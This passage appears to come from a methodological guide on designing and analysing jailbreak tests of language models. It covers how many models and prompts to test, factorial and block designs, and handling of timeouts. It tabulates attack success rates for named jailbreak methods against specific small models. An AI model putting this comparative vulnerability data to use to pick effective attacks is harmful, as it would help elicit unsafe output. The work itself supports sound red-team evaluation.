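Comparing at equal computation also has a drawback when the models differ in size. Under GCG, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 took 20 times as much computation to reach the halfway mark as the 0.5-billion-parameter version. Most of that difference reflects size rather than better resistance, because the larger model has 14 times as many parameters and needs correspondingly more computation for each response. Equal computation is therefore the right basis for measuring how much computation an attack takes, but an equal number of attempts is better for measuring how easily each model can be made to comply.

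### What later researchers can repair

Researchers can correct some mismatches between finished studies if the testers kept detailed records. If the responses were saved, a later researcher can score both studies with the same judge, which takes little computation compared with rerunning the attacks. If the records list the attempts in order, the researcher can count only the first attempt per prompt in each study, or the first five, provided the attack did not use later attempts to choose which response to submit. If the studies used different mixes of prompt types, the researcher can reweight the results to reflect the same mix.

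If a study ran the model without the system prompt or with a faulty template, reanalysing the saved responses is not enough. The correct setup would have produced different responses, so someone has to run the attack again. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments for their case study because the existing records were not detailed enough to reanalyse. They also found that papers often define the ASR ambiguously and leave its calculation out of the published code, in which case a reader can't tell whether two rates need correcting before they can be compared.

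## What can a test of three models say about other models?

Nguyen and colleagues tested persuasive rewording (PAP), in which a language model rephrases each harmful request using persuasion techniques, and its success rate varied widely between models. With Qwen3-30B as the judge, the attack succeeded on 22% of 50 prompts against Llama 2-7B, 100% against Vicuna-7B and 36% against Qwen3-8B. Pooling the three gives 79 successes in 150 runs, or 53%, with a 95% interval of about ±8 percentage points by the usual formula.

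The estimate of 53% ± 8 is sound for the average of these three models, though the interval is slightly too wide because the formula treats the differences between the models as sampling noise. The interval is far too narrow for small open models in general.

### Fixed and random factors

A factor is fixed if the conclusion is only about the levels tested, such as these three models. It is random if those levels are a sample and the conclusion is about the larger set they came from. NIST drew the same distinction for benchmark questions.

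Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, illustrate this with a hypothetical brain-imaging study. The study's title could state that a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak", or that it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. Most researchers would choose the second title, but to justify it they need to allow for the chance that other nouns and verbs would give a different result.

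In a safety test, prompts are usually a random factor, since few people care about exactly those 50 requests. Models can be either. If they are random, and each of *m* models gets the same *n* prompts once, the average success rate has a standard error of

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_M^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_P^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{mn}}.$$

Here σ_M² is the variance of the models' true success rates, and σ_P² is the variance between prompts in how well they work across models. σ_R² covers everything else, including prompts that work unusually well on one model. The number of prompts divides the second and third terms but not the first, so adding prompts cannot reduce the uncertainty from testing few models.

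Suppose the models' true rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, so that σ_M² is 0.0225, and the other two variances are 0.05 and 0.1375. With three models and 50 prompts, the standard error is 9.7 points. Increasing the number of prompts to 500 lowers it only to 8.8 points, and adding more can't bring it below 8.7. Testing six models on 50 prompts lowers it to 7.2 points and takes 300 runs, compared with 1,500 for three models on 500 prompts.

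### Three rates as a sample of three

To generalise from the PAP result to other models, a tester can treat each model's success rate as one observation. The three rates have a mean of 52.7% and a standard deviation of 41.6 points, so the standard error of the mean is 41.6/√3, or 24.0 points.

Three observations also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation, so the interval needs a multiplier larger than 1.96, taken from Student's *t* distribution. The multiplier depends on the degrees of freedom, which here are one less than the number of models. Three models give two degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 4.30. The resulting interval is 52.7 ± 103 points, which covers the whole range from 0 to 100%.

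The calculation is rough because the *t* distribution assumes that the models' rates follow a bell curve, but rates cannot go below 0 or above 100%, and Vicuna's is at the limit. Still, three rates this far apart provide little information about the average for other models. Testing the same three models on unlimited prompts would lower the standard error only from 24.0 points to about 23.8.

Three models can support a firmer conclusion when their results are similar. Under Nguyen and colleagues' keyword rule, translation into low-resource languages succeeded on 92%, 100% and 96% of prompts. The same calculation gives an interval from 86% to the maximum of 100%. The rule checks only for the absence of stock refusal phrases, but the result generalises better than the PAP result because the models varied so little.

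Another approach does not assume a bell curve. If the tested models and the next one are random draws from the same population, each is equally likely to be the most vulnerable. The next model therefore has a 1/(*m* + 1) chance of being more vulnerable than all *m* tested models, ignoring ties. The table shows this chance and the width of the *t* interval when the models' rates have a standard deviation of 15 points and prompts are unlimited.

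| Models tested | 95% interval for the average rate | Chance that the next model is more vulnerable than all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ± 37 points | 25% |
| 5 | ± 19 points | 17% |
| 8 | ± 13 points | 11% |
| 10 | ± 11 points | 9% |
| 20 | ± 7 points | 5% |

For someone worried about the worst case, the last column may matter more than the average. Even if an attack fails against three models, there is a one-in-four chance that the next model is weaker than all three, though perhaps only slightly.

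### The argument in psychology

The warning about fixed factors comes from research on language. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised colleagues who tested many people on a few words and then drew conclusions about language in general. Their statistics accounted for differences between people but not between words. Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Edmund Coleman had made a similar complaint in 1964.

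Westfall and colleagues found that the problem persisted in brain imaging. In 63 of 100 randomly selected experiments, the researchers used several stimuli and clearly meant to generalise beyond them. Westfall and colleagues knew of no primary study in the field that had treated both participants and stimuli as random.

They also simulated how much this overstates the evidence. When stimuli varied moderately, accounting for that variation reduced the standardised effect (the effect divided by its uncertainty) by 17% in experiments with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, and by 67% in experiments with 64 participants and 16 stimuli. Adding participants increased the overstatement because it shrank the only source of error included in the usual analysis.

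Safety testers often overlook that the models they test are a sample, and adding prompts then makes them more likely to mistake a difference on those models for a general one. Suppose two attacks are equally strong on average across all models, but the gap between them varies from model to model with a standard deviation of 15 points. A tester tries both on three models, with 50 different prompts for each pairing of attack and model and success rates near 30%, and pools the runs. A standard test will report a significant difference about 31% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. With 500 prompts per pairing, that rises to about 71%. When the test reports a difference, the attacks usually do differ on those three models, but neither is stronger in general.

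Treating a factor as random can also make a test too conservative. Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* showed that tests allowing for only one source of variation could, in extreme cases, produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate, but that the corrected tests were very conservative when items varied little or when the treatment had much the same effect on every participant. A tester whose models all behave alike could therefore miss a real difference with a test designed for models that vary a lot.

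### Comparing attacks and comparing groups of models

The number of models needed also depends on what the tester is comparing. If every attack runs on every model, a model that is generally easy to break raises all the attacks' success rates, and subtracting one attack's rate from another's cancels this shared effect. The interaction remains, which is the extent to which the gap between attacks changes from model to model.

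In Nguyen and colleagues' results, GCG's success rates under the same judge were 18% on Llama 2, 34% on Vicuna and 28% on Qwen3, so PAP led by 4, 66 and 8 points. Pooling the runs gives a lead of 26 ± 11 points, which is clearly above zero. Treating the three leads as a sample of models gives 26 ± 86 points, a range that includes zero, because most of the lead comes from Vicuna.

PAP led on all three models, but if neither attack had an advantage in general, one of them would still lead on all three a quarter of the time. As with discordant prompts, the same attack has to lead on at least six models for a significant result.

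Comparisons between groups of models are harder, because each model belongs to only one group and its general vulnerability no longer cancels out. In *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) extend their 2014 power calculations for experiments that sample both participants and stimuli. When only participants are a random factor, a researcher can detect any real difference by recruiting enough people. When stimuli are random too, adding participants but not stimuli generally makes power level off below 100%. The maximum power depends on the size of the effect, the number of stimuli and how much the stimuli vary.

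The same holds when prompts replace participants and models replace stimuli. Suppose a tester compares four open models with four closed ones, the true average rates are 30% and 45%, and models within each group vary with a standard deviation of 15 points. Even with unlimited prompts, the power is about 22%. Reaching 80% power takes 17 models in each group.

Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, point out that if a researcher has too few participants or too few stimuli, the required number of the other rises without limit. Judd and colleagues cite one area of psychology where studies averaged 80 participants but only 12 stimuli, and suspect that researchers mistakenly thought only the number of participants mattered.

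Careful matching can make a comparison fairer. Schuurman (2011) summarises a reply to Clark by Raaijmakers and colleagues, who pointed out that researchers do not always choose words at random. If researchers match the words in each condition closely, or rotate them between conditions, differences between words distort the comparison much less. A safety tester could similarly match open and closed models by size and release date, but the result would apply most directly to models resembling the matched ones.

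### Are larger models safer?

Claims about model size have the same limitation, since each model contributes one point to the graph of size against success rate. For a correlation *r* across *m* models, the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{r\sqrt{m-2}}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}.$$

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship. To be significant at the 5% level, it has to be at least 0.88 in either direction with five models, 0.63 with ten and 0.44 with twenty. With eight models, the number in the MLCommons jailbreak test, the threshold is 0.71.

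Most tests of ten models would miss a moderate correlation of 0.5, because they have only about 30% power to detect it. Reaching 80% power takes about 29 models. Adding prompts helps little. With the variances from the earlier example and 50 shared prompts, a true correlation of 0.70 would appear as about 0.66 on average, so even measuring each rate perfectly would raise the observed correlation by only about 0.04.

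Even with enough models, the effect of size may depend on what else varies. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed ability scores for more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and measured how consistent the relationship between size and raw score was across benchmarks, contributors, architectures and types of deployment. The consistency was 0.53, on a scale where 1 means the relationship is the same everywhere. This implies that the effect of size varied between contexts by nearly as much as its average. If the variation followed a bell curve, larger models would score worse in about one context in seven.

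When Hardy and colleagues instead estimated a general ability underlying all the benchmarks, the consistency of the size effect rose to 0.97. Larger models were therefore more capable overall, but their advantage varied from test to test. These scores measure ability, so they do not show whether larger models resist attacks better. They are still a reason to doubt a general claim about size based on one safety benchmark.

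A tester can compare several sizes of one developer's model that were trained similarly. Differences in their results are then more likely to reflect size, but the conclusion applies only to that model family.

### When the tested models are the ones that matter

Not everyone accepts that models should be a random factor. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) treats test items and prompt wordings as random because the tester could have drawn others, but treats models as fixed because they are deliberate choices with "no meaningful population to sample from". Messing's standard error therefore has no term for differences between models' average scores. Messing instead recommends that testers report how much the result changes from model to model.

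This argument is strong because testers don't draw models at random. They choose models that are popular, affordable or available to download, so an interval based on random sampling is at best an approximation. A company choosing between two products also has no use for the average of a hypothetical population. For Nguyen and colleagues' PAP results, it would need the separate Wilson intervals, which are 13 to 35% for Llama 2, 93 to 100% for Vicuna and 24 to 50% for Qwen3. These are narrow enough to show that Vicuna is much more vulnerable to this attack than the other two, and more prompts would narrow them further.

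Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, instead treats both models and items as draws from populations. But it focuses on how well a benchmark separates models, so variation between models is the signal. In a claim about how well an attack works on models in general, that variation is a source of error.

Whether to treat the models as fixed should therefore depend on what the paper claims. They can be treated as fixed if the paper draws conclusions only about the three models it tested. A paper that concludes that persuasion is the strongest attack on language models is generalising beyond those three, and the lack of a well-defined population of models does not make its evidence stronger. Nguyen and colleagues avoid overgeneralising by stating that three small open models cannot establish a general ranking of attacks.

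Regulators may be able to define a population. If 20 models are on sale in a country, a regulator can list them and test a random selection. With *m* tested out of *M*, the part of the standard error that comes from the choice of models shrinks by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1-\frac{m}{M}}.$$

Compared with sampling from an unlimited population of models, testing three of the regulator's 20 reduces the standard error from sampling models by only 8%, while testing 15 halves it. If the regulator tests all 20, only the uncertainty about prompts and repeated attempts remains.

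### Related models and newer ones

A test can provide less independent evidence than its number of models suggests. Hardy and colleagues point out that many leaderboard entries are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Counting each as a separate observation exaggerates precision and gives the largest families too much influence.

Models from one developer may share training data, refusal policies and safety methods, so the design effect for clustered prompts applies to them too. Suppose a test has eight models, four from each of two developers, and the intraclass correlation within a developer is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the eight models provide about as much information as three independent ones. Another model from either developer would add less information than one from a new developer.

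Related models can still get very different results. Vicuna was made by fine-tuning a Llama model, yet it had the highest success rate in the PAP test, while Llama 2 had the lowest. Later training can change refusals a great deal, so testers have to measure how similar related models are.

Newer models raise a different problem, because they were not part of the population that the tester sampled. Llama 2 and Vicuna both date from 2023, and developers have since been able to train models against published attacks. Even a random sample of every model available in 2023 would provide little evidence about today's models unless vulnerabilities had stayed much the same. Testing an older and a newer model from each of several developers gives direct evidence of change, because differences between developers don't affect the comparison within each pair.

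A retest may also need new prompts. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that researchers repeating an experiment should use new stimuli as well as new participants, in case the original result depended on peculiarities of the first set, and that they often need more stimuli. Running both the old prompts and a new set on both generations of models would help separate a general improvement from one limited to requests that developers may have trained on.

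## What is lost when some model and attack pairs are never run?

Plan D in the budget example keeps all six models and all eight attacks but runs only 24 of their 48 pairs. Engineers have long made similar cuts when testing machines, because the number of possible combinations of settings quickly becomes too large to test. In 1945 the statistician David Finney showed that an experimenter can run a chosen fraction of the combinations and still estimate what each setting does. These fractional factorial designs assume that the settings act mostly independently of one another. If the settings interact strongly, a test that leaves out half of the combinations can show a large difference between two identical models.

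### A gap between identical models

In the simplest factorial design, every factor has two levels, coded −1 and +1. Suppose a tester varies the model (old or new), the attack (direct or adaptive) and the prompt set (1 or 2), and codes the second level of each as +1. In an adaptive attack, the attacker rewrites the request after each refusal. The full design has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells. The tester can run only four and picks those whose three codes multiply to +1.

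The two models are identical, but the tester does not know this. Direct attacks succeed on 10% of the prompts in each set, while adaptive attacks succeed on 20% of the prompts in set 1 and 60% of those in set 2.

| Attack | Prompt set | True success rate, both models | Model tested in this half | Model tested in the other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 10% | New | Old |
| Direct | 2 | 10% | Old | New |
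| Adaptive | 1 | 20% | Old | New |
| Adaptive | 2 | 60% | New | Old |

The new model averages (10 + 60)/2 = 35% and the old one (10 + 20)/2 = 15%. This 20-point gap is false because the new model happened to get the adaptive attack on the prompts where that attack works best, even though each model gets one direct and one adaptive attack, and each prompt set once. With 100 prompts per cell, the 95% interval for the gap is about 20 ± 7.5 points. With 1,000 prompts per cell, it narrows to 20 ± 2.4, which makes the false gap more convincing.

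If the tester had run the other half, the new model would have averaged 15% and the old one 35%. The false gap would have been the same size in the opposite direction.

The 20 points are the interaction between attack and prompt set. Switching from a direct to an adaptive attack adds 10 points on set 1 and 50 points on set 2. By convention, the interaction is half the difference between these effects, (50 − 10)/2 = 20. In the half that the tester ran, the new model appears exactly where the attack and prompt-set codes multiply to +1. Subtracting the old model's average from the new model's is therefore the same calculation as measuring this interaction.

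Pashley and Bind (2021), in *Causal Inference for Multiple Non-Randomized Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs*, give the general rule. On average, the estimate of an effect equals that effect plus or minus everything aliased with it. With τ_M for the true effect of the model and τ_AP for the interaction between attack and prompt set, the two halves estimate

$$\tau_M+\tau_{AP} = 0+20, \qquad \tau_M-\tau_{AP} = 0-20.$$

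A tester can work out the aliases before running anything. Write M, A and P for the columns of codes and I for a column of +1s. The rule for choosing the cells is then

$$I = MAP,$$

which statisticians call the defining relation. Any column multiplied by itself gives I, so multiplying both sides by M gives M = AP. In the same way, A = MP and P = MA. Each factor's main effect, meaning its average effect across the other factors, therefore has the interaction of the other two as its alias.

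In this example, the half design estimates the other two main effects correctly. It puts the effect of an adaptive attack at 30 points and the effect of prompt set 2 at 20, as the full design would, because the models are identical and neither effect depends on which one is tested. The tester would see three clear effects and have no way of knowing that the model effect was false.

Running both halves removes the problem. The average of the two measured gaps is the true model effect, 0, and half their difference is the interaction, 20. In a safety test, this doesn't have to take more runs, because the tester can use fewer prompts in each cell. Eight cells with 50 prompts each take 400 runs, as do four cells with 100. With independent prompts, the standard error of the gap between the models is 3.8 points in both designs. Leaving out cells saves money mainly when each new cell has a large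 fixed cost, such as training a model or searching for an attack string that works on many prompts.

### Resolution

The number of letters in the defining relation determines how serious the aliasing is. If a design has several such relations, the shortest one counts. This length is the design's resolution, which statisticians write in Roman numerals. NIST's statistics handbook describes the three common levels:

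- In a resolution III design, main effects have two-factor interactions as aliases. The half design above is of this kind.
- In a resolution IV design, main effects are clear of two-factor interactions, but some two-factor interactions have one another as aliases.
- In a resolution V design, main effects and two-factor interactions are all separate. Their aliases are interactions of three or more factors.

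Higher resolution takes more runs. Eight two-level factors have 256 combinations. The handbook lists a 32-run design of resolution IV for them, but the smallest design it lists that separates all the two-factor interactions has 48 runs. It recommends the lower resolutions for screening, when an experimenter wants to pick out the few important factors from a long list and can check them later.

The handbook also gives an example of a reasonable half design. An engineer is studying how pressure, table speed and down force affect an industrial process, has material for 15 runs, and needs to run each combination of settings in the design twice. The full design would take 16 runs. The half design takes eight, which leaves seven. The engineer can use three to five of these to check whether the process drifts, and keep the rest in case another run goes wrong. NIST recommends this plan only if the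 engineer is confident that the interactions are negligible. If they could be large, it recommends the full design without repeats.

A tester who only wants to compare the two models can choose four better cells than the balanced half by running the direct attack on set 1 and the adaptive attack on set 2 for both models. Both would then score 35%, and the tester would correctly find no difference. The tester can also use a paired test, because both models get the same prompts under the same attack.

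In this design, the attack and prompt set always change together, so nobody could tell which of them made the second condition more dangerous. A resolution II design like this can still be useful to a safety tester who only wants to know the model effect, although the handbook calls such designs "pretty useless for any purpose whatsoever". The model effect is now aliased only with the three-factor interaction, and Pashley and Bind prefer this kind of estimate because three-factor interactions are usually smaller than two-factor ones.

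### Are interactions small in jailbreak tests?

The usual argument for fractional designs is that most interactions are small and get smaller as they involve more factors. This generalisation comes from other fields, so safety testers need to check it. Nguyen and colleagues ran every attack on every model in their jailbreak comparison, so their results can be used to test it. The table gives the success rates with Qwen3-30B as the judge.

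| Attack | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 30% | 32% | 50% |
| PAP | 22% | 100% | 36% |
| GCG | 18% | 34% | 28% |
| PAIR | 8% | 34% | 20% |
| Low-resource languages | 2% | 6% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 0% | 64% | 46% |
| Rewriting | 0% | 64% | 4% |
| Harmful examples in the prompt | 0% | 44% | 2% |

DeepInception is the strongest attack on Llama 2 and Qwen3-8B but seventh of eight on Vicuna. AutoDAN never succeeds on Llama 2 but ties for second place on Vicuna. The order also differs between models under the keyword rule, where AutoDAN is seventh on Llama 2 and ties for first on Vicuna.

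If models and attacks acted independently, the success rate for each pair would equal the attack's average plus the model's average, minus the overall average of 27%. DeepInception averages 37% and Vicuna 47%, so DeepInception should succeed on about 58% of prompts against Vicuna. The actual rate was 32%. Gaps like this between predicted and actual rates account for 30% of the variation across the whole table, nearly as much as the 33% due to differences between attacks. With 50 prompts per pair, chance alone would produce only about a twelfth of that 30%.

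Some of this interaction comes from using percentages. Scores can't fall below 0%, which limits how much weak attacks can differ on a resistant model like Llama 2. Analysing the results on another scale, such as log odds, could make the interaction smaller. But it couldn't remove the interaction entirely, because changing the scale doesn't change which of two attacks scores higher on a given model, and DeepInception scores 30 points higher than AutoDAN on Llama 2 but 32 points lower on Vicuna.

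Nguyen and colleagues ran the experiment only once, on three small models, and gave the attacks different numbers of attempts, so other tests may find smaller interactions between model and attack. Still, a tester can't assume that the interaction is negligible. There is also good reason to expect one, because developers train models against particular attacks, and an attack that relies on complicated instructions may fail on a model that can't follow them.

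### Running 16 of 32 combinations

A fractional design can still work if it keeps the two-factor interactions separate. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) used such a design to study the training of small language models, where each combination requires training a model from scratch. The same structure would also suit a safety test with five two-level factors.

Sengupta compared five changes that a developer can make to a model or its training, each of which can be on or off:

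- G adds a gate to the model's attention layers.
- M uses a different optimiser, called Muon.
- S adds extra normalisation.
- E adds experts, which are small sub-networks that the model switches on selectively.
- H replaces most of the attention layers with another kind of memory.

Five switches have 32 combinations. Sengupta trained the 16 whose codes multiply to +1, so the defining relation is I = GMSEH. That relation has five letters, so the design has resolution V. The 16 results are just enough to estimate the overall average, the five main effects and the ten two-factor interactions.

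The measure was loss, an error score for predicting text where lower is better. Experts lowered it by 0.098 on average, Muon by 0.051, the hybrid by 0.037 and extra normalisation by 0.019. The gate raised it by 0.002, within the margin of error. The largest two-factor contrast was 0.012. The ten two-factor contrasts together account for only about 4% of the variation between configurations, compared with 30% for the interaction in the jailbreak table. In this setting, adding up the separate gains approximates the combined gain well.

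Because some aliases remain, the measured effect of G includes the four-factor interaction MSEH, and the measured GM interaction includes the three-factor interaction SEH. Sengupta trained every configuration a second time with a different random seed, and the GM contrast was 0.011 the first time and 0.012 the second. The repeat shows that there is a real effect, but it can't show whether the effect comes from GM or SEH, because the two change together in every run. A contrast near zero can also result from two large effects that cancel out.

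A change's average effect can also differ from its effect in a particular combination. When Sengupta added the gate to a model with none of the other changes, the loss fell by 0.019, although the gate's average effect in the 16 configurations was close to zero. The model with all five changes had the lowest loss of the 16, but the version without the gate was not among them, so the results don't show whether removing the gate would lower the loss further. Similarly, a safety tester who finds that a system prompt does little on average can't conclude that it does little against the most dangerous attack.

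The repeats did help to measure noise. With one run per configuration, all 16 results are used to estimate 16 quantities, which leaves none to measure how much results vary by chance. Sengupta first estimated the noise from the spread of the effects, assuming that most were close to zero. This gave a standard deviation of about 0.020 per run, while the repeated runs gave 0.0036, less than a fifth of that. Only three of the five changes had a detectable effect under the first estimate, but normalisation and several interactions did too under the second. Safety testers have an advantage here because each cell contains many prompts, so they can estimate the noise within a cell from the variation between prompts.

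A tester could apply the same half design to model, attack, prompt set, judge and system prompt, with two levels of each. With 16 of the 32 cells run, an interaction between attack and prompt set could no longer be mistaken for a difference between the models, though a four-factor interaction still could. No half design with three factors offers this protection, because its defining relation can have at most three letters, one for each factor.

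### Linking six models through eight attacks

Plan D has six models and eight attacks, so two-level designs don't apply directly. Statisticians would treat it as an incomplete block design. Each attack is a block within which the tester compares models, and the block is incomplete because it includes only three of the six. Each model is run against four of the eight attacks.

Ideally, every pair of models would share the same number of attacks, so that every comparison was equally well supported. For *n* blocks of *k* models chosen from *p*, Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026), in *TCARD*, give a formula that yields the average number of shared attacks:

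$$\bar\lambda = \frac{nk(k-1)}{p(p-1)} = \frac{8 \times 3 \times 2}{6 \times 5} = 1.6.$$

Two models can't share 1.6 attacks, so perfect balance is impossible. The best alternative is for nine of the 15 pairs to share two attacks and the other six to share one. This assignment does that:

| Attack | Models tested |
|---|---|
| a | 1, 2, 4 |
| b | 2, 3, 5 |
| c | 3, 4, 6 |
| d | 1, 4, 5 |
| e | 2, 5, 6 |
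| f | 1, 3, 6 |
| g | 1, 3, 5 |
| h | 2, 4, 6 |

Xie and colleagues call such designs nearly balanced, and provide an algorithm that searches for them by swapping one entry at a time. They used the designs to choose which components to include in a prompt, but the counting problem is the same for model and attack pairs.

A design can average 1.6 shared attacks per pair of models and still be poor. Suppose a tester runs attacks a to d on models 1, 2 and 3, and attacks e to h on models 4, 5 and 6. Each model still meets four attacks, each attack still meets three models, and the average is still 1.6. But each model shares all four of its attacks with the other two models in its group and none with the models in the other group.

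The tester then can't compare the two groups at all. Suppose models 1 to 3 were each 10 points more vulnerable than they really are, and attacks a to d were each 10 points weaker. Every cell that the tester ran would have the same rate as before. The data therefore fit "safer models" and "weaker attacks" equally well, and running more prompts wouldn't distinguish them. Shared attacks would, because if models 1 and 3 are both tested with attack f, the difference between their rates can't come from one of them facing an easier attack.

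Leaving out some pairs can reverse which of two models looks more vulnerable, as the results of Nguyen and colleagues show. Over all eight attacks, Llama 2 averages 10% and Qwen3-8B 23%. But if one tester had tried only DeepInception, PAP, GCG and PAIR on Llama 2, and another only the remaining four attacks on Qwen3-8B, Llama 2 would have averaged 19.5% and Qwen3-8B 13%.

A tester can compare two models indirectly even if they share no attack. If models 1 and 2 share one attack, and models 2 and 3 share another, the tester can estimate the difference between models 1 and 3 by adding the two differences. But each step adds noise and assumes that the difference between two models is about the same under every attack. In the nearly balanced design, every pair of models shares at least one attack, so the tester can check this assumption by comparing direct and indirect estimates.

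Even if that assumption held exactly, the gaps would reduce precision somewhat. Plan A spreads the same 4,800 runs over all 48 pairs, with half as many prompts in each. If the noise is independent across pairs, the standard error of a difference between two models is on average about 13% larger in the nearly balanced version of plan D than in plan A.

Interactions between models and attacks add further error. In the jailbreak table above, they are large enough that testing a model on four of the eight attacks, chosen at random, would leave a standard error of about 5 points in its average over all eight. This error would remain even if the tester knew exactly how strong each attack was in general, and running more prompts on the tested pairs would not reduce it. To find out how a particular model handles a particular attack, a tester has to run that pair.

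### When one cell is missing

Results can also go missing by accident. In the three-factor example, suppose the tester ran all eight cells but lost the results for the new model under the adaptive attack on set 1. The tester can still make a fair comparison from the other seven cells if they use them carefully.

Pashley and Bind suggest one way, which is to leave out the old model's result for the same attack and prompt set as well. Both models then average (10 + 10 + 60)/3 = 26.7%, and the gap is correctly zero. The estimate covers three conditions out of four, so it can still be wrong about the overall gap if the models differ more, or less, in the lost condition. (Pashley and Bind's printed formula for this estimate also includes the interaction between the other two factors, but that term cancels out, as the equal averages here confirm.)

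A standard regression does worse. If the tester fits only the three main effects to the seven cells, the new model appears 5 points more vulnerable than the old one. In effect, the tester is filling in the missing rate as 40%, when it was really 20%. Including every interaction doesn't solve this, because seven cells can't determine eight quantities. Pashley and Bind warn that the software will drop an interaction, which amounts to assuming it is zero, and that the usual output doesn't make clear how this affects the other estimates.

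### When runs fail

Planned gaps are better than accidental ones because the tester chooses them before seeing any results, so they can't depend on how the model would have responded. Gaps caused by timeouts can depend on this, since long, elaborate jailbreak prompts are more likely to exceed a small model's time limit and may also be the most likely to succeed.

*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* tested six models on 73 jailbreak prompts each, but many runs ended without a response that the judge could score. The last column of the table shows how much these runs could matter by giving the lowest and highest possible attack success rates on all 73 prompts. The lowest rate assumes that every unscored run would have been safe, and the highest assumes that every one would have been harmful.

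| Model | Completed | Harmful | Harmful, of completed | Harmful, of all 73 | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 53 | 49 | 92% | 67% | 67 to 95% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52 | 36 | 69% | 49% | 49 to 78% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 55 | 8 | 15% | 11% | 11 to 36% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 42 | 7 | 17% | 10% | 10 to 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 55 | 1 | 2% | 1% | 1 to 26% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0 | 0 | – | 0% | 0 to 100% |

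Llama 3.2 1B timed out on 31 of the 73 prompts. Its success rate on completed runs is 17%, with a Wilson interval of 8 to 31%, but that interval assumes that the unfinished runs would have succeeded at about the same rate. Without this assumption, the rate across all 73 prompts could be from 10 to 52%. Allowing for sampling error at both ends widens the range to about 5 to 63%.

The study divides by all 73 prompts, which counts every timeout as safe. This is reasonable for estimating how often an attacker would get harmful text from this model on this hardware within this time limit. It is wrong for estimating how often the model would comply, because a faster computer could turn a timeout into a harmful answer. The choice also affects the ranking, since Qwen 3 1.7B looks slightly more vulnerable than Llama 3.2 1B across all prompts but slightly less vulnerable across completed ones.

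Whatever the missing runs would have shown, Gemma 3 1B is more vulnerable than Llama 3.2 1B on these prompts, because its lowest possible rate, 67%, is above Llama's highest, 52%. Qwen 3 4B completed no runs, so its results support no conclusion, and its 0% should not appear beside the other rates as if it were a good score. Rerunning the timed-out prompts with a longer time limit would narrow these ranges more than adding new prompts that might also time out.

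Failures in trial runs also removed four of the study's ten models before the jailbreak test began. In an earlier test with 94 simpler prompts, none of these four produced a harmful response, while four of the six remaining models did. That test is a poor guide to how the missing four would have done on the jailbreak test, because Llama 3.2 3B also produced no harmful responses in it but then gave harmful answers to 36 of the 52 jailbreak prompts it completed. The earlier results are therefore only weak evidence that the six are more vulnerable as a group than the original ten.

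## Which cuts cost the least precision?

A tester who can't run a full test can use generalizability theory to estimate how much each possible cut would reduce precision. The theory comes from educational testing, where examiners face a similar choice between setting more essay questions and having more graders mark each essay. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in a 1972 book.

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) describes the two steps of generalizability theory. A generalizability study (G study) estimates how much each source of variation contributes to the scores. A decision study (D study) then uses those estimates to choose the measurement conditions. In a safety test, the G study is a small pilot and the D study is a calculation that needs no further runs.

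### From a pilot to a prediction

Suppose a tester wants to know how often role-play attacks succeed against one model. The result depends on the prompts, how the tester words the role-play, and the randomness of the model's answers. To separate these sources of variation, the pilot runs several wordings on the same prompts and repeats each combination several times.

The variance between repeats of the same prompt and wording gives the repeat component directly. To get the prompt component, the tester takes the variance of the prompts' average scores and subtracts the part that comes from noise between repeats. If the true components are 0.05 for prompts and 0.04 for repeats, and each prompt gets five attempts with one wording, the average scores will have a variance of about 0.05 + 0.04/5 = 0.058. Subtracting the 0.008 from repeats leaves 0.05. The tester gets the wording component in the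 same way from the wordings' average scores.

The pilot needs repeats because a tester can't otherwise tell an interaction from run-to-run noise, as Stanford AIMS Lab explains. The pilot should also include every combination of the levels it tests. Hardy and colleagues' leaderboard data covered the combinations of their four factors only sparsely, so they did not rely on individual estimates of the more complicated interactions.

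The design study divides each component by the number of levels that the planned test will average over. With *n*_P prompts, *n*_W wordings and *N* runs in total, and assuming no interactions, the predicted standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_P^2}{n_P}+\frac{\sigma_W^2}{n_W}+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{N}}.$$

Suppose the wording component is 0.001, so that success rates have a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points across wordings. This value is illustrative, like the other two. The table shows four ways to use 100 runs on one cell.

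| Design | Prompt term | Wording term | Repeat term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 100 prompts | 0.0005 | 0.0010 | 0.0004 | 4.4 points |
| 1 wording, 20 prompts, 5 times each | 0.0025 | 0.0010 | 0.0004 | 6.2 points |
| 5 wordings, all on the same 20 prompts | 0.0025 | 0.0002 | 0.0004 | 5.6 points |
| 5 wordings, 20 different prompts each | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0.0004 | 3.3 points |

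The wording component is a fiftieth the size of the prompt component, but it contributes more than half of the variance in the first design because the test averages over 100 prompts and one wording. With one wording, the standard error can't fall below 3.2 points however many prompts the tester adds. Dividing 100 prompts among five wordings brings the standard error almost as low as 3.2 points with 100 runs.

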